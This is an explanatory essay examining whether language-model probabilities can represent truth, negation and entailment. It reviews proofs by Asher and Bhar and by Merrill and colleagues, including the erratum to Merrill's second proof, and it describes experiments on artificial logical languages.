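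The argument works against a gambler who bets according to string probabilities, but a chatbot responds to an offered bet in words. Asher and Bhar offered ChatGPT some bets, but the results are hard to interpret. They supplied the probabilities themselves, 0.6 for "It is not the case that the weather is humid" and 0.88 for "The weather is dry and sunny", and treated the two sentences as equivalent, although a dry day can be overcast. ChatGPT wrongly agreed that they were equivalent and reasoned badly about the bets, but it chose the one with the higher expected payout.

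### Normalising over a sentence and its negation

The first of the three failures has an easy repair, which is to ignore all other strings and divide:

ν(φ) = μ(φ) / (μ(φ) + μ(not φ)).

The new values for a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities, in billionths.

| Sentence | μ(sentence) | μ(its negation) | ν(sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
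| John has a cat | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| John has at least one cat | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| John has at least two cats | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| John has a cat or he doesn't | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

The other two failures remain. The first two sentences are equivalent but get different values, and the last sentence is a logical truth but gets the lowest value. It would get exactly 1 only if its negation had a probability of zero, which softmax rules out. There is also a new failure, because "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat" but now gets a higher value. A real model might give better values than these, but not because of normalising. The values also depend on which negation one picks. If "John has no cats" has a probability of 2,000 billionths, using it in the first row lowers 0.75 to 0.60.

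Normalising is safer when the options are short answers. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from other wordings can't change which answer wins if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "yes" has 0.6, "no" has 0.3 and all other strings together have 0.1, "yes" wins however one divides the 0.1 between the two answers. With whole sentences, nearly all the probability lies on other strings, so the condition practically never holds.

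Asher and Bhar found a similar effect. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, to answer yes-or-no questions, then gave them sentences like "There was no red car" and asked "Was there a red car?" The large versions made no mistakes. Asher and Bhar attribute this to the models treating "yes" and "no" as the only possible continuations, which approximates the logic of negation in a simple setting.

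Asher and Bhar prove that a function on sentences obeys all the laws of probability only if it can be read as a distribution over possible worlds. Repairing every failure at once would therefore require something like the table of John's cats for the whole language. Just three hundred logically independent sentences divide the possibilities into 2³⁰⁰ kinds of world, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Does a long chain of reasoning have to go wrong?

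Proposition 2 of the same paper is about chains of reasoning, in which each step should follow from the earlier ones. By Proposition 1, the model can at best give each valid step a high probability below 1. The chain rule multiplies these, so the probability of the whole chain falls with every step. Asher and Bhar conclude that the model will at some point give an irrelevant sentence a higher probability than the valid next step, and so "eventually will surely hallucinate".

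But the falling product is the probability that the model writes exactly this chain, so it is not evidence about whether the chain is valid. It falls in the same way for a cake recipe. If a model always has two valid ways to continue and picks one with equal probability, any 1,000-step chain it writes has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and contains no mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on a different quantity from the probability of the whole chain. Whether a model gives an irrelevant sentence a higher probability than the valid next step depends on that step's probability *given the chain so far*. This is only one factor in the product, and it doesn't have to fall as the chain grows, so it can be 0.99 at both step 10 and step 10,000.

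A better argument for the same conclusion is that errors accumulate. If each step has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n steps without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, that is about 0.00005. Arbuzov and Dong (2025) reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the risk of error is not spread evenly over a text. In the studies that have measured it, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If the number of risky decisions stops growing at some point, the total risk of error stops growing too.

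In *LongProc* (2025), a test of long step-by-step outputs, the accuracy of early-2025 models generally fell faster with length than a constant error rate would predict. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives an exponential decline for a single uninterrupted run under idealised assumptions, but on the same analysis, splitting the work into segments with resets keeps errors from accumulating. So how quickly a model goes wrong depends on its error rate and on how people use it, and can't be inferred just from the fact that it outputs a distribution over strings.

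In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that this is well beyond the certification a mathematics journal would normally demand. Anthropic's formal proof has about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). If the model had given every line a probability of 0.9, the whole proof would have had a probability of about 10⁻³³⁴⁰ and still been just as valid.

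The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an even longer proof, of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies all 17 million lines as correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations that the proof's main theorems depend on and found no errors.

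A model that works with Lean can find out that a step has failed and try another, so these proofs don't show how often a model would go wrong in one unchecked run. They also don't refute Proposition 2, since it sets no length by which an error must occur. But for the same reason, the proposition gives no reason to distrust a chain of any particular length, although Asher and Bhar wanted it to explain mistakes like Llama's, which took only a few sentences.

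Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't depend on string probabilities. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) describes one by Xu and colleagues, who use a diagonal argument from computability theory to show that any language model, regardless of its training, gives false outputs for infinitely many inputs. The rate of hallucination can still be negligible, because those inputs can be a tiny share of the ones people enter. These errors are factual, and a model could make them without ever contradicting itself.

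### Negation as subtraction

The remedy that Asher and Bhar propose is to stop treating "not" as just another token. In their system, which they call Λ, the language model only assigns probabilities to sentences without negation, and a rule calculates the rest:

μ(not φ) = 1 − μ(φ).

Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 0.80, "Toulouse" at 0.15 and "Marseille" at 0.05. The rule then gives "The capital of France is not Paris" 0.20, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95. These add up to 2, whereas the probabilities of alternative next sentences can't add up to more than 1. Asher and Bhar accept this and reinterpret each number as the share of all consistent continuations that are compatible with the sentence. Most texts compatible with "not Toulouse" are also compatible with "not Marseille", so the shares overlap, much as sets of worlds do.

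A second rule says how to continue after a negation:

μ(a | not b) = μ(a) × (1 − μ(b | a)) / (1 − μ(b)).

After "The capital of France is not Marseille", "Paris" rises to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The system also assigns 0 to every contradiction of the form "φ and not φ" and 1 to its negation. It translates "if φ, then ψ" as "not both φ and not ψ", the textbook reading that Edgington rejects.

This rule works well only when the positive sentences exclude one another, as they do for capitals. Suppose a model completes "Paris is a" with "city" at 0.6 and "capital" at 0.4. The rule gives "Paris is not a city" 0.4 and "Paris is not a capital" 0.6, although both are false. The values for the positive sentences still depend on how the model divides probability among alternative strings, and subtracting them from 1 doesn't change this. The rule also doesn't ensure that "John has a cat" and "John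 owns a cat" get the same value.

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. In one, BERT and RoBERTa had to fill in a missing word in pairs such as "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ...". Both models often gave the same word for the two sentences in a pair, here "school". RoBERTa did so in 1,038 of 2,926 pairs, and in 743 after extra training on answering questions. With Λ the number fell to zero. Λ takes the five most likely words for the positive sentence and reverses their order for the negative one, so the first choice comes last. This guarantees that the two answers differ, but the new answer may not make the negative sentence true.

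In a second, more informative experiment, Llama 2 had to decide whether one sentence entails another when either or both contain a negation. Adding Λ raised its accuracy from 71% to 80% on one dataset and from 43% to 72% on another. After Llama 2 was trained further on sentence pairs, adding Λ raised its accuracy on the second dataset from 46% to 73%. (The paper's introduction mentions a 91% improvement on one dataset, which matches none of these figures, even as a relative gain.) Most of the improvement on the second dataset came from pairs with a negated premise. Without Λ, Llama 2 got only 11% or 12% of those right, while guessing among the three possible labels would get about a third right.

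When Asher and Bhar gave Λ the correct labels for the underlying sentence pairs instead of Llama's, it reached 94% and 96%. The logical rules were therefore nearly good enough, and most of the errors Λ made with Llama's labels came from Llama's judgements about which sentences follow from which. Logic can derive the probability that "not φ" is true from the probability that "φ" is true, but the probability for "φ" has to come from another source.

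### Can a model learn "every" from strings?

A year earlier, in *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and three colleagues had made the broader claim that training on strings can't teach a model the full meaning of "every". If so, it can't teach entailment either, since the definition of entailment uses "every".

A world is described by a list of its objects, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue", which may go on forever. "Everything is blue" is true in a world if its list never contains "not blue". The model trains on lists up to some finite length. It is defined as having learned "every" if, on the hypothesis that everything is blue, it gives each list that fits a probability above some fixed threshold and each list that doesn't fit a probability below it.

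The proof again uses the chain rule, by which each new entry multiplies the probability of the list by a number below 1, so the probability of a long enough list of blue objects falls below any threshold. If each "is blue" has probability 0.99 and the threshold is 0.5, the list falls below it at the 69th object. A second version skips this step and instead assumes that the model assigns all hypotheses equal probability before training. Lists of n objects are compatible with many hypotheses about what "every" requires of later objects, and the training data favour none of them.

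Asher and colleagues generalise the result with the Borel hierarchy, which classifies sets of infinite strings by how complicated they are to define. In the simplest sets, a beginning of fixed length settles membership, as with lists whose first ten objects are blue. A model can learn these sets, up to some maximum length. "Everything is blue" is one level higher, because a finite beginning can refute it but never confirm it. "Something is blue" is on the same level, because a finite beginning can confirm it but never refute it. Under the paper's assumptions, a model can't learn either of these or anything more complicated, such as whether a whole conversation is consistent. Asher and colleagues accept that a finite sample is probably enough for many nouns, adjectives and verbs.

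The fixed threshold has the same flaw as Proposition 2, since it penalises long lists. A simple device can sort finite lists of any length correctly by reading each list from left to right and recording whether "not blue" has appeared. Whether training produces such a rule depends on what kinds of rule a network learns easily. The second version of the proof assumes that the learner has no preference for simple rules. On that assumption, a child couldn't learn "every" either, because a child also encounters only finitely many examples. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their claims hold under different assumptions about learning and haven't explored ways of restricting the hypotheses.

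They also tested some models of the time. After short lists of coloured objects, BERT always answered that everything had the colour in question, even when one of two objects didn't. RoBERTa answered correctly for all 9 lists in which every object had the colour, but for only 4 of the 53 lists with an exception, and for none of those with five or more objects. In January 2023, ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for the hearts. The theorem doesn't predict these results, because it implies that each model has a limit but not where that limit lies. Success with ten objects, or with ten thousand, would also have been consistent with it.

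The proofs in the paper don't seem to have received a direct published reply. The mathematics of 2026 is relevant to them, though, because the Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about every one of a function's infinitely many zeros. A finite proof can cover them all without listing them by using rules of inference for "every", which a model can learn to write as strings. Asher and colleagues count the ability to reason correctly with a word as part of knowing its meaning. By that standard, the computer-checked proofs are evidence that a language model can handle "every" over an infinite domain, even though the probability of the string it writes still shrinks with every line.

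## A proof that entailment can be recovered from sentence probabilities

A year before *Limits for Learning with Language Models* claimed that entailment can't be learned from strings, Merrill and colleagues published a proof that suggests it can. What people write depends on what they believe. Somebody who believes that John has two cats may well write that he has at least one, and is unlikely to write that he has none. The frequencies of texts therefore contain information about the conditions under which sentences are true. A language model that had learned those frequencies perfectly would contain the same information, and Merrill and colleagues try to recover entailments from it.

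Merrill and colleagues compare the probabilities of pairs of sentences. The arithmetic of the previous section doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out reading the probability of a single sentence as its probability of truth. Knowing which comparison to make requires an exact description of how writers choose their sentences. Merrill and colleagues give two, one simple and one more realistic. The proof for the simple description is short and correct, but the proof for the realistic one turned out to contain a mistake.

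### Writers who pick true sentences at random

Merrill and colleagues represent everything a writer believes as one possible world, w. A *uniformly truthful speaker* picks each sentence at random, with equal probability, from those that are true in w. The text stops when the speaker picks the end mark, #, which counts as true in every world. If n(w) sentences are true in w, including the end mark, each has a probability of 1/n(w) at every step, and false sentences have a probability of zero.

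A language model has no access to w. It learns from texts by many writers with different beliefs, so the probability it should give a text is an average over belief worlds, weighted by how common each world is among writers, p(w). Write xy for a text that starts with the sentence x followed by the sentence y. The first theorem is that

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx).

In words, after writing x, the speaker is exactly as likely to write y as to repeat x. The proof takes three steps:

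1. A writer can produce xx only if x is true in the writer's world, and then does so with probability 1/n(w)². So p(xx) is the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all worlds where x is true.
2. A writer can produce xy only if both sentences are true. So p(xy) is the sum of the same terms over the worlds where x and y are both true.
3. The difference p(xx) − p(xy) is therefore the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over the worlds where x is true and y is false. Every term is positive, so the difference is zero exactly when there are no such worlds, which is the definition of entailment.

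To illustrate the theorem, suppose that writers are equally likely to believe that John has zero, one or two cats. Suppose also that the language has only two sentences, A ("John has at least one cat") and B ("John has at least two cats"), plus the end mark.

| Belief | True sentences | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| No cats | # | 1 |
| One cat | A, # | 1/2 |
| Two cats | A, B, # | 1/3 |

Only writers who believe there are two cats write B, so p(BA) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. Since p(BB) is also 1/27, B entails A. The probability p(AB) is again 1/27, or 4/108. But writers who believe there is one cat can also produce AA, so p(AA) = 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 13/108. Since p(AB) and p(AA) differ, A does not entail B.

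In this example, the continuation probability p(A | B) is only 1/3, although A is certain to be true given B. This is far too low as an estimate of truth, because the probability is divided among all the things one can truthfully write next. But B and the end mark also follow B with probability 1/3 each, and this equality shows that B entails A. A continuation probability can therefore be a poor estimate of truth and still reveal entailment when compared with the right probabilities.

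For this speaker, we can learn more than whether A entails B by dividing p(AB) by p(A#), the probability of writing A and then stopping. The result is (4/108) / (13/108) = 4/13, which is the share of writers of the one-sentence text "John has at least one cat" who believe that he has two. So the ratio is the probability that B is true, at least according to the writer. It is lower than the 1/2 we would get by only ruling out the world without cats, because writers who believe he has two cats have more to say and are less likely to write only A. When x entails y, the ratio is 1, so p(xy) = p(x#) is also a test for entailment, which Merrill and colleagues list as a corollary.

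Real writers don't choose sentences this way. A natural language has infinitely many sentences, and nobody can pick from infinitely many options with equal probability. People also prefer some true sentences to others (for example, they prefer "John has a cat" to "John has at least one cat"), and they hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row.

Entailment can still be recovered if the only complication is that writers prefer some sentences to others. Suppose each sentence has a fixed weight, and writers pick among the true ones in proportion to these weights, much as Emerson and Copestake's speaker picks among true predicates by frequency. The ratio p(xy)/p(x#) is then the probability that y is true for somebody who writes only x, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the weights of y and the end mark. The ratio p(yy)/p(y#) equals this factor, because y is certainly true after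 y. Dividing the first ratio by the second therefore gives the probability that y is true, and x entails y exactly when the two ratios are equal.

### Writers who weigh information against effort

However, fixed weights don't capture how the likelihood of a sentence depends on what has already been said. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of a text that begins "I have two cats." It would be odd to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it. "One is orange" is fine. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such judgements by the principles that cooperative speakers follow, which include saying what they believe to be true and saying as much as the listener needs and no more.

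The second description of writers in the 2022 paper is a *Gricean speaker*, who trades off informing a listener against the cost of speaking. The listener starts with a probability ℓ(w) for the speaker's world and has a new probability ℓ(w | z) after reading a text z. The information in the text is the increase in the logarithm,

I(z; w) = log ℓ(w | z) − log ℓ(w),

and the speaker produces the text with a probability proportional to

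exp(α × I(z; w) − c(z)).

Here c(z) is the length of the text or some other measure of its complexity, and α is a positive number that sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. With α = 1, a text that doubles the listener's probability for the right world is twice as likely as a text with the same c(z) that leaves that probability unchanged.

When a sentence y follows x, only the information that y adds to x counts. The factor exp(α × I(y | x; w)) multiplies the fixed weights of the previous section's simpler speaker. It equals 1 if the listener learns nothing new and is greater than 1 if y raises the listener's probability for the speaker's world. A false sentence makes a literal listener rule out the speaker's world, so the factor is 0. Franke points out in *More on speaker utility* that the sentence's utility is then negative infinity, which builds truthfulness into the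 model.

The proposed test for entailment is the same as with fixed weights:

p(xy) / p(x#) = p(yy) / p(y#).

On the right side, neither the second y nor the end mark gives the listener new information, so the ratio depends only on their costs. The left side is the same cost factor multiplied by the average bonus for y, taken over people who write x and then stop. If x entails y, the listener already knows y after reading x, so the bonus is always 1 and the two sides are equal. Subtracting the logarithm of the right side from that of the left therefore gives a score that is zero whenever x entails y. The 2024 paper explains intuitively that a score of zero means y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

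### The mistake in the second proof

The theorem also included the converse, that a score of zero occurs only when x entails y. In October 2023 Benjamin Spector and Emmanuel Chemla found that the proof of this direction fails, and Merrill and colleagues added an erratum to their paper. A score of zero means that the average bonus is 1. The step from there to a bonus of 1 in every world relies on a lemma that does not apply when some sentences carry negative information. An average of 1 can also come from many zeros and a few large bonuses.

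The example in the erratum is "I'm not in North America" followed by "I'm in a US state". The two sentences are true together only in Hawaii. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in fifty people who write just the first sentence is in Hawaii, and that the second sentence would be so informative there that its bonus is 50. The average is then 1/50 × 50 = 1, so the score is zero, as for an entailment, although the two sentences nearly contradict each other. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the test detects entailment or near contradiction without distinguishing between them. They suspect that near contradictions may be rare in practice, but concede that the recovered semantics "could still be fundamentally lossy".

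The test can also fail on pairs of sentences that are not close to contradictory. Take a fair coin, a literal listener, α = 1 and four sentences of equal cost: "heads", "tails", "heads or tails" and the end mark. Someone who has written "heads or tails" has told the listener nothing. If the coin landed heads, adding "heads" would double the listener's probability for the right world, so its bonus is 2. If it landed tails, the bonus is zero. The average is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, so by the test "heads or tails" entails "heads". By the same calculation it also entails "tails". Yet half of the people who write "heads or tails" believe that the coin landed heads, so "heads or tails" and "heads" are far from contradictory.

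The coincidence depends on α. With α = 2, the bonus is 4, the average is 2, and the test correctly finds no entailment. But nobody knows the value of α for human writers, or whether a single value fits them all, so we can't assume that cases where the test fails are rare.

After the erratum, a score of zero is still equivalent to entailment for uniformly truthful speakers and for speakers with fixed weights. For Gricean speakers, entailment still guarantees a score of zero, so a score clearly different from zero rules entailment out. But a score of zero no longer establishes entailment for these speakers, and that guarantee matters most to anyone who wants to discover entailments.

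Other comparisons could catch these errors. "Tails" can follow "heads or tails" but never follows "heads", so "heads or tails" can't entail "heads". Likewise, "I'm in France" can follow "I'm not in North America" but not "I'm in a US state". If speakers never say anything they believe false, and the language has a denial for every sentence, then x entails y exactly when the probability of x followed by the denial of y is zero, and no ratios are needed. This is the same construction as the one from sets of consistent continuations, and it again fails with real models because softmax never gives a probability of zero. Merrill and colleagues' test was attractive because it compares probabilities that are all above zero and doesn't need a denial for each sentence.

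### What the proofs assume about writers

Both speakers write only what they believe. The test recovers the conditions under which people say a sentence, and these are its truth conditions only if people say it when they believe it true. Many people write "I'm starving" when they are merely hungry. If everybody did so as readily as when they were really starving, speakers who were uniformly truthful in all other respects would be as likely to follow "I'm hungry" with "I'm starving" as to repeat "I'm hungry". By the first theorem, the test would then wrongly count "I'm hungry" as entailing "I'm starving".

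Entailment can still be recovered when some texts are insincere. A careful liar, or a novelist who keeps a story consistent, writes as if a different world were the actual one. Merrill and colleagues include such a case, with the lines "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago", from a poem in the voice of the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók. They count Ragnar's world as one of the belief worlds in the average, alongside that of a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Nobody has to believe in either world, as long as each text fits some possible world. Irony, exaggeration and texts that quote both sides of an argument are more of a problem, because they often fit none.

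A Gricean speaker must also want to inform the listener. Asher and Lascarides note that models that rely on strong cooperation don't apply to conversations such as courtroom cross-examinations and political debates, where the participants' motives conflict. A witness can answer truthfully but choose the least informative answers available, in which case the formula's information bonus would be wrong, perhaps even reversed.

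Gricean speakers avoid redundancy because their listener absorbs everything at the first reading. In practice, people repeat themselves because listeners misunderstand and forget, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge. People can also write sentences that follow from earlier ones when they summarise, explain or draw conclusions. If writers value a restatement in new words more than a verbatim repetition, an entailed y becomes too likely after x compared with y after itself, and the score is no longer zero. The assumption that speakers avoid redundancy is the first to fail in practice. On most collections of natural sentence pairs, trained models give entailed sentences a higher score than others, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

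The proof also assumes that every possible world has some writers who believe in it. If nobody believed that John has exactly one cat, "at least one cat" and "at least two cats" in the example would be true for exactly the same writers, p(AB) would equal p(AA), and A would seem to entail B. Real texts contain many such gaps. Almost everyone who writes about Paris believes that it is the capital of France, so "I live in Paris" would appear to entail "I live in the capital of France", although there are possible worlds in which the capital is Lyon. A few writers who imagine such worlds would be enough for the theorem, but they would change the probabilities too little to detect in any realistic amount of text. One can therefore only hope to recover something closer to "everyone who believes x also believes y" than to entailment.

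The reverse problem arises when people don't see what follows from their own beliefs. Suppose the Riemann Hypothesis follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. A mathematician who accepts the axioms but rejects the hypothesis then believes x and rejects y, although x entails y. No possible world matches these beliefs, because everything that follows from what is true in a world is also true in it. A perfect model of what such mathematicians write would still miss the entailment. The theorem applies more safely to entailments that are obvious to every competent speaker, like those about John's cats.

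The proof does not require the writers to be right. If all of them were wrong about how many cats John has, B would still entail A, because entailment concerns all worlds and not only the actual one. For the same reason, recovering every entailment would not show which sentences are true. The weights p(w) describe what writers believe or pretend to believe. Merrill and colleagues note that a model trained on sincere falsehoods will repeat them, and that this is consistent with their assumptions.

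### From ideal probabilities to real ones

The theorems are about the probabilities that a language model is trained to approximate, not the ones it has learned, so they don't formally contradict *Limits for Learning with Language Models*. Merrill and colleagues start from a perfect distribution over a finite set of sentences, whereas Asher and colleagues ask what a model can learn about unboundedly long strings from finite examples. Training could fail to find entailments that are present in the ideal probabilities. The theorems apply more naturally to pretrained models than to chatbots.

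To see how much text one would need, Merrill and colleagues first consider estimating each text's probability by counting how often it occurs. For a rare text, a reliable estimate requires a large collection. If a pair of sentences occurs once in a billion texts, a million texts will usually contain no example of it. Even a small absolute error can distort a test based on ratios, because the probabilities themselves are tiny.

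They estimate the number of training sentences that would guarantee a good approximation as

n = 128 × 21^(ℓ+1) / (δ × ε²),

where ℓ is the length of the sentences in words, ε is the permitted error in the score, and δ is, roughly, the permitted chance of exceeding it. The 21 comes from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whose uncertainty about the next word of English was about as great as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Each additional word therefore multiplies the requirement by 21. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁰ sentences for sentences of four words, which was roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words, or ten million times that.

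These figures probably underestimate how many sentences the guarantee requires. The test uses pairs of sentences, so the appendix doubles the cost term for a pair, but the next step drops the factor of two from the exponent. Restoring it gives about 10¹⁶ sentences for four words and 10³² for ten. The figures also allow an error of 1 in the score, which is large. In the cat example, A followed by B scores log(4/13), about −1.2, while an entailment scores zero, so an error of 1 could make the two almost impossible to tell apart. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 requires a hundred times as much text. However, the formula comes from a worst-case bound, so fewer sentences might be enough in practice.

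| Sentence length | Published estimate | With the factor of two restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 10¹⁰ sentences | 10¹⁶ sentences |
| 10 words | 10¹⁷ sentences | 10³² sentences |

On either set of figures, counting is impractical for all but very short sentences. Language models can do better because they give sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written, using what those sentences have in common with others. In small artificial languages with simulated Gricean speakers, even a very simple model separates entailed pairs from the rest better than counting does.

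But Merrill and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to English, because the test depends on p(yy), the probability of the same sentence twice in a row. Models are trained to predict texts that actually occur, and such repetitions are so rare that a model's estimates of p(yy) could be badly wrong even if it predicted text almost perfectly on average. The problem is worst for the speakers the theorem assumes, who have no reason to repeat anything. If the cost of each sentence were known independently, one could compare p(xy)/p(x#) directly with the costs instead of using p(yy), but then the entailments would no longer come from text probabilities alone.

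### Recovering entailment from any kind of speaker

The paper's last theorem drops the assumption that speakers are Gricean. It gives the condition under which a single formula can recover entailment from text probabilities, whatever the sentences of the language mean. For a given kind of speaker, such a formula exists if and only if every pair of meaning assignments that yields different entailments also yields different probabilities for at least one text.

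The first half of the proof is that if two assignments give every text the same probability but disagree about whether x entails y, no formula based on those probabilities can be right about both. The second half is that if no two assignments conflict in this way, the complete list of text probabilities determines all the entailments. The formula then consists of looking up the list in a table that pairs every possible list with the correct entailments.

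Nobody has this table, and the proof neither gives a method for constructing it nor guarantees that a computer could work out its entries. Still, given the theorem, the erratum's finding that one formula fails for Gricean speakers doesn't mean that their texts lack the information about entailment. In the coin example, a further comparison was enough to find it.

Merrill and colleagues consider the theorem's condition very weak, because it is uncontroversial that meaning influences what people say. From this they infer that ideal language models fully encode all semantic relations. But meaning can influence what people say even if the condition fails, because the condition requires every difference in entailment, however small, to show up somewhere in the probabilities. If people wrote "I'm starving" in the same circumstances whether it meant they were starving or only that they were hungry,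 the condition would fail for that sentence.

The table would also be valid only for a known kind of speaker with a known distribution of beliefs. Somebody who has only the texts has to infer the meanings, beliefs and speaking habits together, and different combinations can produce the same texts. If "at least two cats" always appears where "at least one cat" could, the two phrases may mean the same thing, or everyone may believe that people with cats have at least two. More sentences will often settle the question, for instance if somebody writes "John has exactly one cat". No theorem about ideal speakers can establish that they always will, because that depends on what people happen to write.

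## Experiments with artificial languages

With an artificial language, researchers can check exactly whether a model has recovered the truth conditions of sentences, because they decide when each sentence is true. For English, they have to compare the model with people's judgements, which are sometimes wrong or divided. Researchers write a program that produces text in the artificial language and train a model on that text. They can also change the truth conditions while keeping the grammar the same, to see how much the meanings matter.

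### Simulated Gricean writers

Merrill and colleagues tried their entailment test on a language with three possible worlds and seven utterances. Each utterance is a string of three digits, one for each world, with a 1 if the utterance is true in that world and a 0 if it is false. So 100 is true only in world 1, 110 is true in worlds 1 and 2, and 111 is true in all three and also marks the end of a text. A program picked a world at random and produced a text as a Gricean speaker would, with α, the weight on being informative, set to 5.

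They generated corpora of between 2 and 10 million texts and trained two models on each. One assigns each text its relative frequency in the corpus. The other, a trigram model, predicts each utterance from the two before it. They then computed the entailment score for about 1.1 million pairs of short texts. As the theory predicts, the score was on average much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for the others. The trigram model separated the two groups better and did better on long texts. This is unsurprising. Leaving out the end mark, only 78 sequences of three utterances are free of contradiction, compared with 177,144 sequences of ten, so a corpus covers the sequences of three much sooner.

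Merrill and colleagues plot the separation and describe it as better than chance, but they do not report an accuracy, so it is unclear how many pairs a fixed cutoff would classify correctly.

The simulation also could not easily have exposed the mistake in their proof. Writing 110 and then 100 is like writing "heads or tails" and then "heads", which the test mistakes for an entailment when α = 1. With α = 5, the average bonus is 16, far from the 1 that indicates entailment, so the mistake doesn't show. The same is true of every pair of single utterances that are compatible but where the first doesn't entail the second.

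### What a learner can get from assertions

A year earlier, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question for programming languages in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", which fail if the two sides differ. Because programmers expect their tests to pass, a corpus of code contains many true statements about which expressions have the same value.

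To find the most that anyone could learn from such statements, the 2021 paper assumes a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the right answer. The learner has to build a representation of each expression after finitely many questions. A second program then has to decide from the representations alone whether two expressions are equal in a given context. If the program always decides correctly, the learner *emulates* the meaning of the language.

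Emulation is possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, since 2 + 6 equals 8 both on its own and inside 2 + 6 + 4. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and it uses that string's position in the list as the representation. The search stops at 4 for both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, so they get the same number. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. The representations show which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is.

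Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. Suppose a function returns "True" if a number n is less than another number M. Each program gives n but not M, which could be any whole number or infinity. A learner tests many values of n up to 1,000, and the function returns "True" every time. M may be infinite, or it may be 1,001, in which case the function returns "False" from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner ends up with the same representations in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Testing more values doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be a finite number larger than every n tested.

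Observations could refute the hypothesis that M is infinite but never confirm it, so the proof resembles the argument that a model can't learn "every" from finite lists. The proof requires perfect answers over an unlimited range. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, a learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They present the result as a limit on learning from text without access to what the text is about. But somebody who studied the language by running programs would have the same problem, since each run also tests only one n. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to understand than code.

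### A language of logic, with and without context

These proofs don't show what ordinary training achieves. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2023), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained models from scratch on a logical language with the symbols T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and brackets. Each training example joins two sentences with the same truth value, as in (T∧F)=(F∨F). Neither side is ever just T or F, so no example directly gives a sentence's value.

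In the transparent version, the symbols have their usual meanings. In the context-dependent version, (¬T) also turns every T in the expression it is joined to into an F, and (¬F) turns every F there into a T. For example, ((¬T)∨T) is true in the transparent version because its second half is true, but false in the context-dependent version because the second T counts as F.

One model used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that predicts the next token, and the other used the design of RoBERTa, which fills in gaps. To test them, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal states whether two new sentences have the same value. They also compared probabilities directly by putting a new sentence before an equals sign and a frame such as (T∧_). That frame has the same value as whatever fills the gap, so they counted the model as right if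 it gave the correct symbol a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Model design and test | Transparent | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2, stronger probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2, probabilities of T and F | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa, stronger probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa, probabilities of T and F | 95.4% | 50.4% |

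Guessing would get 50% right. Comparing two probabilities was therefore an excellent way to tell whether a new sentence in the transparent language was true. This held for RoBERTa even though the simple probe found nothing, so a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

The context-dependent language was harder for both designs. GPT-2 averaged 91.1% on it across five frames, but this average is misleading because the standard deviation was 19.9 points. Since no frame can score above 100%, four frames must have scored almost 100% and the fifth about 56%. How well the probabilities tracked truth therefore depended heavily on the wording of the question.

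The sentences in this language also differ from "John has two cats" in that their values follow from the rules alone, as with "2 + 2 = 4". A model can therefore calculate them without any information about which world is actual.

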